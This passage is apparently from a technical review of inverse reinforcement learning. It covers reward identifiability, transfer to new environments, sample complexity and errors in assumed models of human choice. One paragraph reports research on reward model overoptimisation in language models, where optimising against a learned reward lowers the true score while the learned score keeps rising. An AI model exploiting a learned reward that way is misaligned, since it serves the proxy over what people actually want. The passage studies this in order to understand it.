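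Some recovered rewards do transfer to new environments, under stronger assumptions. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) assume that the observed agent maximises causal entropy and that its true reward depends only on the current state. They prove that if a learner finds a state-only reward that produces the observed policy, that reward also produces the right policy under every other transition function. Conversely, they prove that when the true reward depends only on the state, any learned reward that transfers to every transition function must also depend only on the state.

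Their proof requires the original environment to meet a condition called decomposability. Roughly, the environment must let the learner separate the effect of the current state from the effect of the next one. An environment in which every day state leads to a night state, and every night state to a day state, would not meet this condition. The learner could add any constant to the reward of every day state without changing the agent's choices, but the resulting reward would be wrong in a new environment where the agent could stay in day states.

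The algorithm, adversarial IRL, trains a policy and a classifier against each other. The classifier learns to tell the observed agent's steps from those of the policy, and the policy learns to produce steps that the classifier can't tell apart. The classifier's score for a step is

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g is the learned reward and h absorbs any shaping. If the score could be any function of the state and action, it would converge on log π(a | s), the reward that merely restates the agent's behaviour. With the split, in deterministic environments with a state-only true reward, g converges on the true reward plus a constant.

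Fu and colleagues tested this by training simulated agents on a known reward and hiding that reward from the algorithm. They report that the state-only rewards still produced optimal or nearly optimal behaviour after significant changes in the environment's dynamics, while methods that did not account for shaping failed. The test shows that the method works when its assumptions hold at least approximately, but not whether human rewards depend only on the state.

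In the coffee kitchen, the state-only restriction corrects the robot's original mistake but leads to another. The robot can no longer conclude that its owner enjoys running the machine, so it explains the brewing by the value of a full cup, which it puts at 3.05/0.81 = 3.77. When there is a thermos on the counter, it correctly pours a cup. But the owner also dislikes brewing, and because the learned reward can't depend on actions, the robot has accounted for this dislike by giving coffee a lower value. It will therefore run the machine however rarely it works. For example, if brewing succeeds only one time in ten, the robot still brews, even though brewing is then worth −1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 5 = −0.55 to the owner.

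### Transfer from more than one environment

A learner can allow for costs of this kind if it has other information. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove that a reward that depends on both the state and the action is guaranteed to generalise to new transition functions only if the learner knows it up to a constant. Potential shaping leaves one free number for each state, so the learner has to determine all but one of these numbers.

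Their paper also covers agents that obey a safety constraint, such as a limit on expected cost. Under standard regularisation assumptions, such an agent behaves exactly as if it had no constraint but its reward included a penalty for each unit of the cost. A driver who keeps average fuel use below a quota would look like one who has no quota but pays for fuel. Ordinary IRL can recover the reward with this penalty included, but the penalty is specific to the original roads and quota. If either changes, the recovered reward may no longer give the right policy.

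We can remove the remaining freedom by watching agents with the same reward in two different environments. When the door out of B works, R1 and R2 both predict that a noisy agent with β = α = 1 picks the better action 73 per cent of the time. When the door is jammed, R1 predicts that the agent stays put 73 per cent of the time, while R2 predicts that it pushes at the door more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Each environment allows its own set of shapings, and we can rule out any reward function that doesn't fit the behaviour in both. In this example, that determines the reward up to a constant.

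Earlier work, including that of Cao and colleagues, established this for a learner that knows both policies perfectly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the result can fail when the learner knows the policies only approximately. The paper constructs two environments with two states each. In one, the agent's actions have no effect on where it goes. In the other, one action in one state has a slight effect. Perfect knowledge of both policies would determine the reward up to a constant, but the negative of the true reward fits them almost as well as the true reward does. In a third environment, where the agent has real control, a machine that optimises the negated reward performs badly.

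What matters, then, is how much the two environments differ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with an angle θ between the sets of shapings that the environments allow. It is 0 if some shaping other than a constant fits both, and it grows as the sets diverge. If each observed agent is within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, then the loss in any new environment is at most

ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2)),

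where η and σ are positive numbers that depend on the environments, the range of possible rewards and the way the agent randomises. The agents must take every action with positive probability, as maximum causal entropy agents do, and every state must come up often enough. The loss counts the entropy bonus as well as the reward, and the machine has to keep the same bonus when it optimises.

This guarantee holds for every possible transition function, but the bound can be enormous. With two states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, α = 1 and rewards no larger than 1 in absolute value, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's explicit formula multiplies ε̂ by more than 10¹⁶. The multiplier rises further as the agent becomes less random. A different kind of entropy lowers it, though it is still above 10¹⁰, and the learner can't choose the entropy for convenience because it is an assumption about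 how the observed agent behaves. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that the formula covers the worst case and that better constants may be possible.

They also show that the reward recovered from a single observed agent can't transfer exactly to all nearby environments unless the learner restricts the reward functions it considers, but it can transfer approximately. Even with perfect knowledge of the agent's policy, the bound on the loss grows with the square of the largest distance between two candidate reward functions and shrinks as the new environment becomes more like the old one.

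This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding of rewards at the maximal distance after arbitrarily small changes, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the rewards. Their theorem is about transition functions, but a change in the discount factor shows why a limit helps. In the two rooms, the ranking reversed when the discount factor fell from 0.9 to 0.89 only if the potential of B was below −100, which means a reward of more than 100 for leaving B. If no reward can exceed 10, the net penalty is at most 0.1 and the best policy stays the same. The learner therefore needs to know in advance how large the true rewards could be, and it cannot learn this from the behaviour, which fits the large rewards just as well.

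Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also ran experiments in a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent an extra square. They recovered a reward from two simulated agents, one in a north wind and one in an east wind, using between 1,000 and a million demonstrations. They then tested it in a south wind and in a windless grid where they had shifted the effects of the actions. Stronger wind made the two training environments more different, and the recovered reward transferred better, as the theorem predicts.

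## How accuracy grows with the number of observations

Sampling error shrinks as the number of observations grows, but ambiguity stays the same. After 10,000 mornings, the learner's estimate of how often the coffee drinker brews is accurate to within half a percentage point. Sample-complexity theory is the study of how many observations a learner needs for its answer to be good enough. Usually, this means that the probability of an error larger than ε must be at most δ. An algorithm that meets this requirement is called "probably approximately correct", the source of Russell's phrase "probably approximately aligned learning".

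### Locating the feasible reward set

Theorists often start with a learner that can query any state, action and step. Each query returns one sample of where the action leads and one sample of what the observed agent does in that state. Someone who watches real people has to wait until they happen to reach the state of interest. Free querying is therefore the easy case, and a lower bound on the data needed there is informative about harder cases.

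Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove such a bound for an optimal agent that acts for a fixed number of steps, with no discounting and with rewards between −1 and 1. Their learner estimates the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the observed policy is optimal, rather than trying to find the true reward function. The estimate counts as accurate if, for every reward function in either the true set or the estimated set, the other set contains one that differs from it by at most ε for every state, action and step.

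For any algorithm that achieves this, there is an environment in which the expected number of queries is at least of the order

(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S),

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, H is the number of steps, and log is the natural logarithm.

Most of the formula comes from having to learn where actions lead. There are SAH combinations of state, action and step. An error in a transition probability is multiplied by the value of the next state, which can be as large as H, so the probabilities have to be accurate to about ε/H. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so each combination needs about (H/ε)² of them. The extra S arises because an action can lead to many different states, and the learner's estimate has to be accurate for every combination of values those states might have.

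The proof uses environments in which a small difference is hard to find. Suppose every action in some state leads to a plus state or a minus state with equal probability, except one action that reaches the plus state 51 per cent of the time. The agent then stays where it landed for the remaining 19 steps. If the plus state gives 1 per step and the minus state gives −1, the unusual action is worth 0.38 more than the others. An agent that never takes it can't be pursuing that reward function, unless some other reward makes up for the 0.38. The learner can't draw this conclusion until it has found the unusual action, and telling 51 per cent from 50 per cent reliably takes nearly 40,000 samples of a single action.

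For an environment with 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the expression above comes to 84 billion. But it leaves out the constants, which matter a great deal here. The theorem itself, which holds for δ up to 1/32, gives

(1/1024) × (H³SA/ε²) × (½ log(1/δ) + S/5),

or about 17 million queries. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the learner can pool its samples, and the bound falls to 1.7 million.

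Metelli and colleagues also analyse a simple algorithm that samples every combination equally often, and show that it matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. In this example, their formula guarantees that the algorithm stops after at most about 8 trillion queries. The theory therefore describes well how the number of queries grows as ε shrinks (halving ε roughly quadruples it), but the number that is always enough is more than 400,000 times the number that some environments require.

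The learner needs far fewer observations of behaviour than of the environment. The 17 million are samples of the environment, for a learner that already knows the policy. A separate theorem covers a learner that knows the environment but not the policy. If the agent takes each action either never or at least 10 per cent of the time, the lower bound in the same example is about 11,000 observations. The bound doesn't depend on ε, because the learner can infer no more about an optimal agent's rewards from how often it takes each action than from whether it ever takes it. If that minimum is 1 per cent instead, the bound rises to about 115,000. The bound goes to infinity as the minimum goes to zero, since the learner can then never be sure that it has seen every action the agent takes.

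With its 17 million queries, the learner can find the set of candidate reward functions, but not which of them is true. The set still contains the reward function that is zero everywhere. An ε of 0.1 means that the learner has located the boundary of this set accurately, but two reward functions inside it can still differ by the full range from −1 to 1.

Extra assumptions can shrink the set of candidate rewards, but some make the set harder to estimate. One such assumption, which Fu and colleagues used to make rewards transfer, is that rewards depend only on the state. Suppose the left lever opens a green room with probability 0.501 and a red room otherwise, while the right lever opens each with probability 0.5. The agent always pulls the left lever. If only the rooms carry rewards, green must be at least as good as red. But a learner that estimates the first probability as 0.499 will conclude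 that red is at least as good as green. If the true rewards are 1 for green and −1 for red, the closest candidate that fits this conclusion gives both rooms a reward of 0, so each reward is off by 1.

Without the restriction, the learner could have kept the true rewards for the rooms and explained the agent's choice by adding a reward of 0.002 for pulling the left lever. Metelli and colleagues prove that small errors about the environment always cause only small errors in the unrestricted set of rewards. They also show that this fails for state-only rewards, for rewards that must be the same at every step, and for rewards under which the best action must be better than the others by a fixed margin. In the last case, the estimated set can be empty.

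### Large state spaces and reward compatibility

An environment with 100 states is small. A car's position and speed take continuous values, so no learner can query every state. Algorithms for large problems need structure that lets them generalise from the states they have seen to new ones. One such structure is the linear Markov decision process, in which each action in each state has d known features, and the rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of these features.

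Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove that this structure isn't enough to make the feasible set learnable. The number of observations of the agent still has to grow at least in proportion to the number of states, even if the agent never randomises and the learner can ask what the agent does in any state. With a continuous state space, no finite number of observations is enough. The difficulty lies in learning the agent's policy. If the learner already knows the whole policy, the number of exploratory episodes it needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

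The features can also leave no useful reward function in the set. An optimal agent's actions must score at least as high as the alternatives, so with linear rewards, some weighting of the features must separate the actions the agent takes from those it avoids. If no such weighting exists at any step, the only linear reward function left in the set is zero everywhere.

Lazzati and colleagues measure how incompatible a candidate reward function is with the observed behaviour, instead of testing whether it belongs to the feasible set. A candidate's non-compatibility is the difference between the expected total reward of the best possible policy and that of the observed policy, both calculated under that candidate. It is 0 for exactly the reward functions in the feasible set.

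In their example, a diner chooses once between a muffin, a cake and a bad vegetable soup. She likes the muffin slightly more than the cake and hates the soup, so she always takes the muffin. The table compares her true reward with three candidate rewards. The last column shows how much true reward a machine loses if it orders the item with the highest candidate reward.

| Reward function | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Non-compatibility | Regret |
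|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cake just ahead of muffin | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Soup far ahead of both | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Soup just ahead of muffin | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 | 2 |

The feasible set excludes all three candidates, although the first is nearly right. Non-compatibility distinguishes the first candidate from the one that puts soup far ahead. But it gives the same score of 0.01 to the first candidate and the one in the last row, even though a machine using the latter would serve the diner soup. Non-compatibility measures how badly her muffin does under the candidate's rewards, whereas regret measures how badly the machine's choice does under hers. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge this limit and explain that someone who always eats the muffin gives no information about cake or soup.

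What the new measure offers is a quantity that a learner can estimate in large environments. The algorithm, CATY-IRL, works in two phases:

1. It explores the environment without any reward function, and collects enough data to plan well for whatever reward function it meets later.
2. Given a candidate, it estimates how much the observed agent earns under it from the demonstrations, and how much the best policy would earn from the exploration data. It accepts the candidate if the difference is below a chosen threshold.

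In linear environments, the algorithm needs at most on the order of (H³d/ε²) × log(1/δ) demonstrations and (H⁵d/ε²) × (d + log(1/δ)) exploratory episodes, ignoring other logarithmic factors. Neither bound depends on the number of states. Here ε is the error in the estimate of a candidate reward's non-compatibility, which is a total over all H steps. If the threshold is also ε, then with high probability the algorithm accepts every reward function in the feasible set and none with a non-compatibility above 2ε.

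Fewer observations are enough partly because the question is easier. Estimating how much reward a driver gets under a given reward function only requires averaging over the situations the driver usually meets. A state that comes up once in a million trips barely affects that average, but finding the feasible set requires knowing what the driver does there too. Ignoring rare states is reasonable when describing the driver, but a machine with different abilities might visit those states all the time.

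*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) extends the approach to agents that are not quite optimal, provided that the learner knows a range for how far they fall short. Allowing for imperfect agents doesn't change the rates in the paper's bounds. The paper also covers fixed datasets, where the number of observations needed depends on coverage as well. Both papers are theoretical, and the 2024 one leaves experiments out of scope. It also describes the assumption that the environment is linear as too strong for many real applications.

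### Weak preferences

The feasible set is the right target if the agent is optimal. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational or maximises causal entropy, perfect knowledge of its policy reveals how it ranks all policies, but Skalse and Abate show that nearly perfect knowledge doesn't always reveal the ranking even approximately.

"Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification" examines when a behavioural model can tolerate a small error in the policy, such as the error left by a finite sample. Suppose the STARC distance between the learned reward and the true one must be at most some tolerance. The paper proves that the model guarantees this if and only if any two reward functions further apart than the tolerance produce policies that differ by more than the error. If two very different reward functions produced almost the same policy, a small error could lead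 the learner to mistake one for the other.

They then prove that no continuous behavioural model meets this condition for any tolerance below 1, the largest possible distance. A model is continuous if small changes in the rewards cause only small changes in the policy, which is true of both noisy models. The proof shrinks a reward function and its negative towards zero. As the rewards shrink, they have less effect on the agent's choices, and the two policies approach each other. But the STARC distance ignores scale, so the distance between the two reward functions stays at 1.

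The simplest case has one state and two actions. If a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 gets 0.01 from the first action and −0.01 from the second, it picks the first with probability 0.505. If the rewards are swapped, the probability is 0.495. The learner's best guess is that the agent prefers whichever action it has chosen more often. The table shows how many choices the learner must see for this guess to be right 97.5 per cent of the time.

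| Rewards of the two actions | Preferred action chosen | Choices needed | Regret per choice if the guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 88% | 5 | 2 |
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 55% | 380 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 and −0.01 | 50.5% | 38,000 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 and −0.001 | 50.05% | 3.8 million | 0.002 |

When preferences are already weak, making them ten times weaker multiplies the number of choices needed by a hundred. No fixed number of choices is enough for every agent, because preferences can be arbitrarily weak.

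This is less alarming given the last column, which shows that when a preference is hard to detect, the agent loses little if the learner gets it wrong. With β = 1, the expected regret after 10,000 choices is at most about 0.0034, whatever the rewards are, and this limit falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of choices. So in this example there is a uniform guarantee for regret in the agent's own units, but not for regret as a fraction of what was at stake, which the STARC distance tracks.

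But the guarantee in the agent's own units depends on knowing β. An agent with β = 0.01 and rewards of 1 and −1 behaves exactly like the agent in the third row, but a wrong guess loses it 2 units of reward per choice instead of 0.02. A learner that doesn't know which agent it is observing can't conclude from a weak preference that the stakes are low.

Knowing a minimum strength of preference also restores the normalised guarantee in this example. If the learner knows that the two rewards differ by at least 0.2, then 380 choices are enough for every agent it could be watching. Skalse and Abate point out that the problem in their proof arises only near the zero reward function, which a real agent is unlikely to have, and they suggest considering only reward functions above a minimum size. But that minimum has to apply to the difference between the actions, after removing everything that doesn't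 affect the ranking. Rewards of 100.01 and 99.99 are large, but the agent still chooses the better action only 50.5 per cent of the time, the same as with rewards of 0.01 and −0.01.

The learner doesn't need a known minimum preference strength to identify a clear preference. If the agent picks the first action 880 times out of 1,000, its preference is plainly not weak relative to its randomness. If it picks that action 505 times, the learner can report that the data are inconclusive and keep observing. The learner needs a known minimum only to guarantee in advance that a certain amount of data will be enough. A learner that waits for a clear answer might wait forever if the agent is indifferent.

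Optimal agents raise a similar problem. Their choices show which actions are best, but the learner also needs to know where the actions lead, and errors in the estimated transition probabilities can hide a slight advantage. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) assumes that under some reward function, the agent's action beats every alternative by at least a margin m in every state, with rewards scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1. It constructs a collection of environments in which any method, given too few observed transitions, fails at least half the time to find a reward function that produces the right policy. For a given number of states and a small margin, the number of transitions below which this happens is proportional to 1/m², so halving the margin quadruples this minimum.

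### Measured curves

Komanduru and Honorio also ran simulations to compare five algorithms, including Ng and Russell's and a Bayesian one, with their bound. The test environment had seven states, seven actions and a margin of about 0.0032. For this number of states and this margin, the bound is about 370 transitions. For each sample size, they recorded how often the learned reward function produced the desired optimal policy. All five algorithms succeeded less than half the time at sample sizes near or below the bound, and improved only at sample sizes well above it.

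This supports the bound as a rough guide to where learning begins, but the problem is very small and its discount factor is only 0.1, so the agent hardly looks ahead. The measure of success is also lenient, since any reward function that produces the right policy counts as correct.

The curve that matters most for safety would show how regret falls as a learner sees more human behaviour. It is hard to draw because nobody has a person's true reward function to compare with. Researchers can calculate regret in simulations such as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's windy grid, where they wrote the reward function themselves. With people, they can instead measure how well a model predicts choices it hasn't seen, or whether its recommendations improve, as with Google's routes.

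In language model research, one way to work around the lack of a known true reward is to replace the human with a model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model to pick the better answer in each pair, and trained smaller reward models on those choices. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and checked how the large one scored the results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data gave better results.

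Their curves also show what happens when the optimisation goes too far. One method they studied generates n answers and keeps the one that the learned reward model scores highest. As n grows, the chosen answers move further from what the language model would normally write. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, the gain in true score follows roughly

d × (a − b × d),

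where a and b are positive constants fitted to the results. The true score rises at first, peaks at d = a/(2b), and is back where it started at d = a/b, even though the learned score keeps going up. This is the pattern one would expect from Fluri and colleagues' error-regret mismatch, since stronger optimisation finds the answers that the learned reward overrates. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later reported similar declines in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

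These results come from comparisons, not observed behaviour. Developers choose which answers to compare, so they can ask about answers that people would almost never write themselves. In that respect, collecting comparisons is closer to free querying than to watching. If someone only watches, even a thousand times more data will mostly cover situations that people already enter often.

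## When the assumed model of human choice is wrong

A commuter believes that roadworks have closed the short route to her office. The work finished weeks ago, but she still takes the long route on 95 per cent of her trips. On the rest, she tries the short route, gets through, and thinks she was lucky. She would prefer the short route if she knew it was open, because the time saved would be worth 1 unit of reward to her.

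A learner records her trips and assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and knows which roads are open. The log-odds of her taking the long route are log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, so the learner infers that she prefers it by 2.94 units. The 95 per cent confidence interval is ±0.90 after 100 trips and ±0.09 after 10,000. The true value is −1, which is outside both intervals, so more data only narrows the interval around a wrong estimate. A navigation system that optimised the learned reward would send her the long way every day, at a regret of 1 per trip.

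The learner could not detect its error from the record of her trips, because a preference of 2.94 predicts the 95 per cent exactly. This kind of error is called misspecification.

### How false assumptions enter

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe several ways a learner can infer the wrong preferences when its model of human choice is wrong. If someone walks to a café without knowing that it has closed, a learner that assumes full knowledge concludes that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug widely known not to work may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. A learner can also mistake a person who keeps forgetting passwords for one who likes resetting them.

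The learner can also be wrong about what the person could have done. If a shop has run out of butter and a customer buys margarine, a learner that assumes butter was available infers a preference for margarine. If it wrongly assumes the shop also sold something the customer would never have bought, its inference changes little. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) classifies errors about the available options and finds that some kinds neither help nor harm on average, while others can be catastrophic.

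Even deciding what counts as an action involves an assumption. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether the blow is evidence of the pilot's values depends on mental processes that the video doesn't show.

Steinhardt and Evans illustrate an unmodelled bias with Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and does the work on the last day. Working gives her a reward of −1, and finishing gives her an unknown reward that shrinks slightly with each day of delay. A rational agent would do the work on the first day or never. Steinhardt and Evans ran two learners on her behaviour. One assumed that Alice was optimal apart from an unknown amount of random noise. After six days of delay, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finished the paper on the last day, that probability dropped back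 to roughly its starting value, because the learner now attributed the whole sequence to noise. The other learner allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k, so its value falls steeply at first and then levels off. This learner never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

Long-term plans cause a different problem. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that assigns reward to the work itself predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A learner that identifies the goal but has a slightly wrong model of how the work leads to it could easily predict less accurately. Choosing the model that predicts best would then select the wrong reward function, and the mistake would show only when a shortcut to the goal appeared and the person took it.

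The details of how people work may not reveal what they are working towards. Steinhardt and Evans call it reasonable to expect that they would, but point out that, at the time, simple language models that ignored grammar predicted the next word better than models built on grammar. Most of the available records are also short snapshots of many people. Some online logs follow one person for years, but they will show a student reading course notes and probably not the exam or the job that followed.

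Steinhardt and Evans's hardest case is Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he expects to relapse whatever happens. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour across a wide range of situations, including ones that never arise. Steinhardt and Evans think the theory is still false, and that an assistant should not offer him cigarettes at random moments. If they are right, predicting someone's behaviour accurately is not enough to establish what they value. A sceptic could reply that Bob does value smoking. Further observations of him smoking would not settle that dispute, because it is about addiction and what it means to value something.

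### What each model tolerates

All three standard behavioural models are wrong about people to some degree, so we need to know which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate give exact conditions under which an error is harmless, assuming unlimited data. For each model, the table lists the agents that don't match it exactly but whose behaviour is still guaranteed to lead a learner to the right answer about their reward.

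| Behavioural model | If the whole ranking of policies must be right | If only the best policy must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Boltzmann-rational agents with a different β | Any agent whose most frequent actions are the best ones |
| Maximum causal entropy | Maximum causal entropy agents with a different α | Agents that behave as the model predicts for some other reward function with the same best policies |
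| Optimality | None | None |

Getting the noise parameter β wrong is harmless because it only rescales the inferred reward. This holds even if the learner is wrong about β by a different factor for each reward function the agent might have. But β must be the same in every state, so this does not cover someone who chooses carefully in the morning and carelessly at night.

The condition for learning the best policy is much looser. A Boltzmann learner gives the highest value to the action the agent takes most often in each state. If that action is always the best one, the learner gets the best policy right, whatever pattern the mistakes follow. (Strictly, the agent must also take every action with positive probability, though Skalse and Abate expect that most sensible algorithms could do without this.) The person who is careless at night meets this condition as long as the best action remains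 the most common.

The diner from the previous section, who likes muffins slightly more than cake and hates the soup, illustrates what is lost under the looser standard. Suppose she takes the muffin 80 per cent of the time and otherwise picks cake or soup with equal probability. With β = 1, a Boltzmann learner puts both cake and soup 2.08 units below the muffin. It will order the muffin, but if the muffins run out, it has no basis for choosing cake over soup.

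The optimality model assumes that every action the agent takes is among the best available and that every action it avoids is worse. Any departure from this assumption therefore leads the learner to a false conclusion. If the agent takes an action that isn't among the best, the learner infers that it is. If the agent avoids one of the best actions, the learner infers that it is worse than the ones taken.

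The commuter fails even the loosest of these conditions, since her most frequent action is the wrong one. She plans with a transition function in which the short route leads to a barrier, while the learner assumes she plans with the real one. Skalse and Abate prove that an error of this kind, however small, breaks the guarantee for all three models, even if only the best policy has to be right. An error in the discount factor also breaks it in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

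The two rooms show how a small error in the discount factor can do this. In the earlier case where B has a potential of −200, the rewards are 0 for staying in A, −179 for moving to B, 21 for staying in B and 200 for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to stay in B, but with 0.89 it is to stay in A. If the agent is slightly short-sighted and acts on 0.89, a learner that assumes 0.9 sees it favour A and infers a reward function equivalent to −1 for every step that ends in B. At 0.9, that function ranks all policies in the opposite order to the true one. A machine that starts in A and optimises the learned reward earns a true return of 0, when it could have earned 10.

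Even an approximately correct answer isn't guaranteed. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that no error in the transition function or discount factor is small enough to guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5. A distance of 0.71 already means that two reward functions are unrelated. They note that published estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely, so a learner is bound to get the discount factor slightly wrong. As with their results about new environments, the proofs rely on reward functions that may be extreme, so a known limit on reward size would help here too.

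Skalse and Abate give a general condition for other kinds of error. If the learned reward may be up to some STARC distance from the true one, each of the two noisy models is robust to exactly those agents that behave as the model would predict for some reward function within that distance of their real one. Skalse and Abate themselves call this condition opaque, and it is hard to use because checking it for a real person would require knowing both their reward function and how they choose.

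### Simulated people with known biases

Simulations can show how much damage typical errors do, as opposed to the worst possible ones. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of departure from rational planning, including random noise, optimism, an exaggerated sense of control over chance events, loss aversion and several forms of short-sightedness. Simulation let them set both the bias and the true reward, whereas real people show a mixture of biases that an experimenter can't set.

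Chan and colleagues' main tests used 20 random environments, each with 10 states and two actions. Three of the states had unknown rewards, each with four possible values, which made 64 candidate reward functions. The learner observed up to 30 steps of behaviour and calculated the exact probability of each candidate. They scored it by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the true reward function, so lower scores are better. A learner that ignored the behaviour and treated all 64 candidates as equally likely would score 4.16.

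When the learner treated every biased person as Boltzmann-rational, with β = 10, it could have made better inferences by ignoring the behaviour. In one example, a short-sighted person on a small grid with two rewards walks to the nearer one because the other is beyond their planning horizon. A Boltzmann learner assumes that the person considered both, and concludes that the nearer reward can't be much smaller than the other.

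When the learner knew the exact bias, every kind of bias except loss aversion had at least one setting at which the learner inferred the reward better from the biased person than from a perfectly rational one. With 30 steps, moderately optimistic people were the most informative.

Rational behaviour can be the same under many different rewards. In a simulated driving task, a car had to merge into traffic, and the learner had to work out which of four reward functions the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead sometimes went off the road to overtake, but only if they cared enough about speed.

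| Driver's planning horizon | Log loss | Equivalent probability for the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 25% |

With four candidates, the learner would have assigned 25 per cent to each without watching any behaviour. It can use the extra information in the mistakes only if it knows how they depend on the reward, and the same is true of a Boltzmann-rational agent's mistakes.

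Chan and colleagues found that approximate knowledge of a person's bias can be enough to help. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did a learner that modelled a person as discounting the future too steeply when the person actually planned only a few steps ahead. But somebody still has to know which kind of bias to include, and each simulated person had only one bias.

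### When small errors stay small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines whether a better model of human behaviour reliably leads to a better reward function. In the worst case it doesn't. For any environment with continuous actions, such as steering angles, and any set of observations, the paper shows how to construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount. Each observed action is the most likely one for that person, yet the learner's squared error in inferring their reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

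The construction makes the person more likely to choose actions within a tiny interval around each observed action, but only for certain rewards. Because the intervals are narrow, the person's overall behaviour hardly changes, but the learner's estimate depends entirely on the probabilities at the observed actions. Hong and colleagues argue that real people are unlikely to have biases that happen to match the dataset in this way.

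Under an extra assumption, they prove a reassuring result:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's predictions from the person's actual choices, averaged over the states the person visits. The assumption, called strong log-concavity, is that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards at a rate of at least c as the reward parameters vary. Roughly, once an action has become less likely as some reward rises, it can't become more likely again as that reward rises further. Under this assumption, halving D halves the bound.

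Hong and colleagues also bound D when the only mistake is in the discount factor. If the person uses γ₁ and the learner assumes γ₂, then D is at most

2kR|γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)),

where k is the number of actions and R is the largest possible reward. This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate, who found that arbitrarily small errors in the discount factor can ruin the inference. The formula shows why it doesn't. With two actions, discount factors of 0.89 and 0.9, and rewards of at most 1, the bound on D is 3.6. That is already loose enough to allow a model that gives a probability of under 3 per cent to something the person always does. With rewards of up to 200, as in the two rooms, the bound is 727. The error is bounded for any fixed limit on the rewards, but the bound can be too large to be of any use.

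The two papers also measure different things. Hong and colleagues set ambiguity aside by assuming that only one reward function fits the data best, and they measure error by the distance between parameters. Skalse and Abate object to that distance for the same reason they chose STARC. They also complain that the log-concavity assumption goes mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it, and warn that relying on the bound where the assumption fails could lead someone to make a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

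Their experiments were more encouraging, because in all of them small errors in the assumed model of human choice led to small errors in the inferred reward. In three grid worlds, a simulated person chose between a nearby reward of 1 and a more distant goal of unknown value, with lava in the way and a 30 per cent chance of slipping at each step. The person either underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted the future too heavily. In a version of the video game Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer the landing pad's position from the flights of a pilot who misjudged the engine's power or was still learning to fly.

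Hong and colleagues also collected flights from 10 people, who tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. They trained a program to imitate these flights, treated the program as the true human policy, and gave the learner a series of models of human choice, ranging from near-optimal flying to the program itself. The closer the model was to the program, the more accurately the learner located the landing pad.

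This is evidence that ordinary human errors don't behave like the adversarial construction. But each task had only one number to infer, and the experimenters knew its value. They could also improve the model of the human because they had the human policy to copy. Someone inferring what people value has neither advantage, and may not be able to tell whether a new behavioural model is closer to the truth.

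### Richer models of people

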